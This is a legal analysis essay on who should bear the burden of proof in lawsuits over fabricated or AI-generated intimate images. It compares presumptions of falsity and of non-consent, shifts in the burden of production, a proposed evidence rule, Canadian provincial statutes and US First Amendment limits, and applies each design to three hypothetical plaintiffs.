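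Consent-based claims for damages face some of the same objections, and the rules that impose liability even when an image is labeled fake are probably the most vulnerable. A state can easily justify punishing a lie that harms someone. When the maker discloses that the picture is fake, the state has to rely instead on the indignity to the person shown, and the Supreme Court was unfriendly to that justification for public figures in *Hustler v. Falwell*. A defender of the statutes can answer that the maker of a photorealistic nude could express any opinion it conveys in some other way.

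The requirement that a picture look real causes plaintiffs much trouble, but it also helps keep the law from covering cartoons, paintings and obvious satire. If an American legislature copied British Columbia's definition, plaintiffs would not have to address whether an image was authentic. The state would also have to explain to a judge why the law did not cover a crude drawing of a naked governor.

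## Proposals to shift the burden of proof

Most of the statutes written for fabricated images still require someone to prove that a picture is fake or looks real. A legislature can keep that requirement and change who has to meet it. Reformers could use four designs:

1. A presumption of falsity. When a private person sues over a private matter, the court takes the image to be false, and the defendant has to persuade the jury that it is real.
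2. A shift in the burden of production. The plaintiff swears that she never posed and produces a clothed photograph that the image matches. The defendant must then bring evidence of where the image came from. If he does, she still has to persuade the jury that it is false.
3. A presumption against consent. The court assumes that the person shown did not agree, and the defendant has to prove that she did, or that he had good reason to think so. Whether the image is real is a separate question.
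4. A special rule for evidence that someone challenges as AI-made. Once the challenger has offered enough evidence of fabrication, the other side must satisfy the judge before using the item as genuine.

The presumption of falsity already applies to private disputes in Iowa and Arizona. According to McConchie, Canadian libel law presumes damage as well as falsity. A reform would extend the presumption of falsity to states that require private plaintiffs to prove falsity.

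Shifting the burden of production resembles the way American courts handle many job discrimination cases. The worker makes a modest initial showing, the employer has to offer evidence of a lawful reason, and the worker still has to persuade the jury. Federal Rule of Evidence 301 gives most presumptions in civil cases the same limited effect. The shift would change less than it seems to, because a plaintiff with a sworn denial and a matching photograph already has a good case. It would still help her, because jurors are ordinarily free to disbelieve a witness who has a stake in the result, even if nobody contradicts her. With the shift, her denial and photograph would establish that the image is fake if the defendant could not answer them.

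Peng and Lee propose a new federal statute for sexually explicit deepfakes that would let courts presume harm and leave the defendant to disprove intent or injury. The plaintiff would not have to prove her distress, but the statute would not change who has to prove the image is fake. It could also backfire, because a defendant who has to disprove her injury has a reason to ask for her therapist's notes.

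Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, proposed a new evidence rule, Rule 901(c). The challenger would first have to show the judge that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated or altered the item. The other side could then use the item only by showing that its value as evidence outweighed its prejudicial effect on the challenger. The federal committee's draft has the same first step, but at the second the other side must show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Both versions shift only the burden of getting the item admitted, so the party that had to persuade the jury about falsity still has to.

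### Presumptions about consent in Canada

Anggadol's guide for Canadian lawyers, *Intimate Images Protection Act* (2026), lists three provinces with a "reverse onus" on consent: Saskatchewan, Newfoundland and Labrador, and Manitoba. Saskatchewan's took effect on September 15, 2018 (Kilpatrick, *Saskatchewan's New Revenge Porn Law*, 2018). Two months later, Newfoundland and Labrador's *Intimate Images Protection Act* (House of Assembly, 2018) required a defendant to establish reasonable grounds to believe that he had "ongoing consent". Manitoba's *Intimate Image Protection Amendment Act* (Legislative Assembly, 2023) uses nearly the same words.

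Marck explains in *Intimate Image Abuse in the Age of Deepfakes*, a two-part article on reforming Alberta's law, that British Columbia makes consent a defence. The person who shared the picture therefore has to prove consent there, as in provinces with a reverse onus. The guide lists British Columbia among the provinces without one, which is true only of the form of its law.

| Province | Who has to prove what about consent | Does the law cover fabricated images? |
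|---|---|---|
| Manitoba | The defendant must show reasonable grounds to believe that she consented | Yes, since 2024 |
| Saskatchewan | The same | Altered images, but perhaps not wholly generated ones |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | The same, for ongoing consent | Probably not |
| British Columbia | The defendant must prove consent, or an honest and reasonable belief in it | Altered images, and AI-generated ones according to official guidance |
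| Alberta | The plaintiff must prove that he knew she did not consent, or was reckless about it | No, though the government announced in March 2026 that it would add them |

Whether a presumption would help the teacher depends on the last column. Newfoundland and Labrador's law covers a "visual recording" made in circumstances where the person could expect privacy. Marck describes a 2026 case in which a Nova Scotia judge, Bronwyn Duffy, held that AI-generated nudes were not "visual recordings" under similar wording in Canada's Criminal Code, because no camera had captured them. If a Newfoundland court read its law the same way, the teacher could use the presumption only by alleging that the nude was a real recording of her.

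Manitoba's *Intimate Image Protection Amendment Act (Distribution of Fake Intimate Images)* (2024) avoids this problem by defining an intimate image as either a "personal intimate image" or a "fake intimate image" and applying the presumption to both. If the parent insisted that the nude was genuine, the teacher could answer that the parent had distributed an intimate image either way. A judge who was sure that it was one or the other might find for her without deciding which. That seems the natural reading of the Act, although a court could require her to prove every element of one category.

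One of those elements could bring the plaintiff's past into the case, because a picture is a fake intimate image only if it is "reasonable to suspect" that the person shown would not consent to it. Marck supports this test because it replaces the question of whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, a question that invites criticism of "risky" behaviour. But if the plaintiff has sold nude pictures of herself, a defendant could argue that the test is not met. The argument is weak, since selling her own pictures does not imply that strangers may make fake ones, but she would still have to answer it.

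The presumption against consent saves the teacher little work by itself. It helps more against a former partner who claims that she agreed in conversation. *From Consent to Control*, a student note by Stall, argues that these laws should be based on control over one's digital identity rather than consent, because the people shown usually don't learn of the picture in time to refuse. The same observation makes the presumption accurate, since people rarely consent to a picture they don't know about.

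A presumption also needs a defendant to rebut it. When nobody knows who posted the image, Marck would let the applicant seek a removal order without naming anyone, but would require her to prove by affidavit that she did not consent. Anyone affected could later have the order cancelled by proving that she had consented. The American model statute, the *Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act*, requires the plaintiff to prove lack of consent even when there is a defendant.

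### Does the defendant know more?

Supporters of making the defendant prove authenticity can argue that he usually has better access to the facts, and courts sometimes place a burden on a party for that reason. The relevant facts are how somebody made the file and whether the woman ever posed. If a parent uses an app to make a fake nude of a teacher, the parent knows both. A neighbour who forwards it knows neither, while the teacher knows that she never posed. Better access to the facts therefore does not justify making the neighbour prove the picture's origin.

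The neighbour does know who sent him the picture, when, and with what caption. A well-drafted shift in the burden of production would require each defendant to provide only what he could be expected to have. The parent would have to produce an original file or a photographer, and the neighbour would have to identify his source. If each recipient named the person before him, the teacher could trace the picture back towards its maker. A neighbour who answered honestly would have met his burden, and the teacher would then have to persuade the jury that the picture was false.

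The reasoning in *Kern v. Bridwell* is that an accuser chose to make his charge. This could justify making the neighbour prove truth, but only if he passed the picture on as an accusation.

The maker may never come to court. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that makers are extremely hard to identify and usually have no money to pay a judgment. It proposes instead to hold companies that develop generative AI liable for defective design if their tools let users make untraceable sexual images of identifiable people. Companies would then have a reason to make images traceable, which would give the teacher the record she lacks. But like Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, this would do little about freely downloaded models.

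### Does proving falsity repeat the injury?

The second argument, that proving an image fake requires plaintiffs to expose themselves again, holds for someone with no source photograph but not for the teacher. A general rule shifting the burden would therefore help the plaintiffs who need it but also relieve many who do not.

Critics can also point out that other plaintiffs suffer when they prove their cases. A woman who sues over a sexual assault has to describe it in court, and she still carries the burden of persuasion. Federal Rule of Evidence 412 protects her by limiting questions about her sexual past. Lawmakers could extend that rule to defamation claims over fabricated images and forbid physical examinations of the plaintiff unless the defendant has independent evidence that the image is real. These limits would help the plaintiff whether or not the burden of proof shifted.

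Limits on questioning would also protect the plaintiff in a way that shifting the burden of proof does not. A defendant who has to prove that an image is genuine has more reason to look for evidence in the plaintiff's life than one who can wait for her to fail to prove it fake. But limits on questioning do not help a plaintiff who has no evidence except her own word. A woman who sues over an assault can describe what happened, while the person shown in a fabricated image has to prove that something never happened.

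### How often do people deny real images?

The remaining premise is that false denials are rare. Suppose that 100 private people sue over sexual images, that 95 of the images are fake, and that the evidence leaves the jury undecided in every case. Putting the burden of proof on the defendants would make five people pay damages for publishing real images, while putting it on the plaintiffs would make 95 people lose although they told the truth.

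Suppose instead that the plaintiffs are candidates for office, and only 60 of the 100 images are fake. The presumption of falsity would then produce 40 wrong results, and the opposite rule 60. The presumption is still the better rule if both kinds of error are equally bad. But if a judge thinks that punishing a truthful speaker is *k* times as bad as leaving a defamed person without a remedy, the presumption does less harm only when the proportion of true denials is above *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 4, the proportion has to be above 80 percent. The private plaintiffs in this example meet that condition, but the candidates, at 60 percent, do not.

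Nobody has reliable figures for these proportions, and in *Hepps* the U.S. Supreme Court treated them as unknowable. Justice Stevens thought a court could often infer something about them, because a plaintiff must first prove fault. If a publisher knew his story was false, for example, then the story was false. The same inference is strong against the person who made a nude image but weak against someone who forwarded it.

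A rule that rewards denials would also attract more false ones. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend": as people learn that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly call it fake. Diamantis and colleagues give the example of Donald Trump, who falsely claimed in 2024 that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake. In a 2023 California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recordings of Elon Musk's public statements might be deepfakes, but the judge was not persuaded.

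The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the effect in *The Liar's Dividend*, first published in 2024. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real political scandals and then saw hypothetical responses by the politicians. When participants read about a scandal, a politician who falsely called it misinformation kept more support than one who apologised or stayed silent. When they saw the scandal on video, the false claim did little to preserve support.

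The result for video is reassuring about false denials, but perhaps less so now, because the experiments were run before convincing video was easy to generate. The experiments also measured support for politicians, which voters may give for partisan reasons, whereas jurors hear both sides and decide what happened. None of the scandals tested involved a plaintiff denying that an intimate picture of her was real.

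A private person has less to gain than a politician from falsely claiming that a genuine image is fake. If somebody leaks a genuine nude of a teacher, she can sue for disclosure of private facts or under a consent-based statute without denying that the image is real, while a false denial under oath is perjury. She might still lie to keep her job or to avoid telling her family. For a candidate, admitting that a sex tape is real may end the campaign even if the leak was unlawful.

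Shifting the burden of production guards against plaintiffs who falsely claim that a real image is fake better than a presumption does, because the plaintiff must have a clothed photograph with the same pose and background, and a genuine nude has no such original. Software can make one by adding clothes, however, so the rule should require a photograph that somebody else published or held before the dispute began. The rule would not help plaintiffs whose images were generated from scratch, who need the help most.

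### Three test cases

The table shows how each design would apply to the teacher, to a candidate for office shown in a leaked sex video that may be genuine, and to a woman whose former boyfriend shared a real video of her and now says AI made it.

| Design | The teacher | The candidate | The woman in the real video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of falsity | She wins unless the parent proves the nude real | Unconstitutional, at least against the press | Useless to her, and harmful if he can rely on it |
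| Shift in production | The parent has to show where the nude came from | A newspaper might have to reveal a source or lose | No help, because she does not claim that the video is fake |
| Presumption against consent | Helps if the statute covers fakes | The result depends on the public-interest defence | Helps, especially if the statute covers both real and fake images |
| Rule 901(c) | Can keep the parent from offering the nude as a true record | Can keep a newspaper from using the video to prove truth | May force her to prove that the video shows her |

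The teacher gains from each proposal. Under the presumption of falsity, she can start by simply denying that the picture is real. If the burden of production shifts, she needs the staff photograph, but then the parent has no evidence to offer in reply. Rule 901(c) matters only if he claims that the picture is a true record, and he would have trouble getting it admitted for that purpose even under the current rules.

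The Constitution limits the designs most in the candidate's case. If a newspaper received the video from an anonymous source and published it, *Hepps* and the earlier cases on public officials would bar any state from making the newspaper prove it genuine. The majority in *Hepps* relied partly on *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), which struck down a California rule that made taxpayers declare their loyalty to get a tax exemption. In *Speiser*, the Court worried that people who have to prove that their speech is lawful will avoid speech near the legal limit.

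Shifting only the burden of production leaves the burden of persuasion with the candidate, so it does not directly conflict with *Hepps*, though it might come close in practice. The newspaper might have to identify its source to show where the video came from, unless a shield law applied. If the court then treated the newspaper's silence as establishing that the video was fake, the newspaper would lose a case over a video that might be real. Lawmakers could exempt matters of public concern, or let the newspaper meet its burden another way, such as with an expert's analysis of the file.

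Rule 901(c) raises a similar problem less directly. The candidate would introduce the video to show what the newspaper published, so the jury would learn of it. But if the candidate's denial and an expert's report triggered the rule, the newspaper would have to persuade the judge that the video was authentic before using it to prove what happened. If it failed, the candidate would still have to prove falsity, but the newspaper would have lost its main evidence. A court could reasonably see this as an ordinary rule of evidence that applies to everyone, or as a way around *Hepps*.

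A presumption against consent avoids the question of whether the image is real but raises a different constitutional problem. The candidate would almost certainly not have consented to the leak, so only a public-interest defence would protect the newspaper. Manitoba narrowed its version of that defence in the 2026 *Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Images Amendment Act*, under which a picture is not in the public interest solely because it shows a public figure. That seems right for an actress, and for a candidate whose private life has no bearing on the office, but it would be harder to apply to a video of a candidate with a lobbyist. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded call about a labour dispute, because the subject was of public concern and he had played no part in the recording. An American court would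 probably extend some protection to a newspaper that published the lobbyist video, unless the images went well beyond what the story needed.

In the third case, the former boyfriend claims that the image is fake. A presumption that disputed sexual images are false could help him, so a statute should let only the person shown rely on it. Rule 901(c) instead protects any party who challenges an item. If he offered an expert's report that the video had traces of AI, the woman might have to persuade the judge that it was real. She could testify about the room and the night, but he might answer that someone faking the video could have known both. She might then have to point to a mark on her body.

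Grimm and Grossman's version would probably be easier on the person shown than the committee's. The judge would weigh the video's value as evidence, which is very high in a case about that video, against its prejudicial effect on the man who shared it. Under the committee's version, the judge would first have to decide that the video was more likely than not authentic. To meet that test, she would have to testify, though her testimony could be enough and a court could hear it in private.

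A statute that covers both real and fabricated images would protect her better. In Manitoba, the former boyfriend would gain little by saying that AI made the video, because the law there also covers distributing fake intimate images. But on the narrow reading of the 2022 federal statute, her claim would fail if the jury believed him.

Canada has reduced defendants' incentive to dispute whether an image is real in criminal cases as well. Since July 18, 2026, its Criminal Code has covered both real recordings and depictions of an identifiable person that are likely to be mistaken for recordings, according to Marck. Prosecutors still have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so a defendant can benefit from uncertainty about a material fact, but whether the image is real is now material less often.

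### Dropping falsity instead

A legislature could also make the image's authenticity irrelevant to the claim. In *Creating a Revenge Porn Tort for Canada*, Laidlaw and Young recommended a fast-track claim in which the plaintiff has to prove only that the defendant distributed an intimate image of her. She would normally get a declaration and an order to remove the image, perhaps with nominal damages. For substantial compensation, she could bring an ordinary action, in which the defendant could plead consent or show that he was not at fault.

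Their proposal grew out of work for the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model laws for the provinces. Marck notes that the resulting report would have excluded wholly invented images, partly because of concerns about artistic expression. The report appeared before software could easily generate a convincing nude of a particular person from scratch, so a legislature adopting the idea now would need a broader definition.

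China has gone further than either. Peng and Lee explain that its Civil Code protects a person's likeness without requiring proof that the content is false or that the defendant intended harm. They do not recommend that the United States adopt this approach. Chinese courts have not settled when a deepfake becomes unlawful, and platforms there remove material widely to avoid trouble with regulators.

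Even if a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that an image is fake, her body may still become evidence, because she has to show that the image depicts her. In *MN v. OP* (2025), described by Marck, a woman told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that she had recognised herself in an intimate image by a birthmark. The tribunal could not find the birthmark in the image and decided that it did not depict her. Nobody had altered the image to resemble her either. The teacher would avoid this problem because the nude has her face, but someone whose face is missing from a picture might not.

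Removing falsity from the claim protects the teacher more than shifting the burden of proof does. If the burden shifts, the parent can still argue that the nude is real or close enough to the truth, and so can ask about her past. If truth is irrelevant, a judge can refuse those questions. The First Amendment objection to claims that ignore truth remains serious in the candidate's case, where only a strong public-interest defence would protect a newspaper that published a genuine video.

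The teacher may also want a court to say that the picture is fake. A judgment that the parent shared an intimate image without her consent would leave the school unsure whether she had posed for it. Some plaintiffs would prefer to leave that question unanswered, while others would sue mainly to have it answered. A legislature could serve both by basing damages and removal on consent and requiring proof of falsity only from plaintiffs who seek a separate declaration that the image is false. *Hepps* left open whether a state could grant such a declaration without awarding damages, so the proposal does not conflict with the decision, though a court might still require the plaintiff to prove falsity if the picture concerned a public matter.
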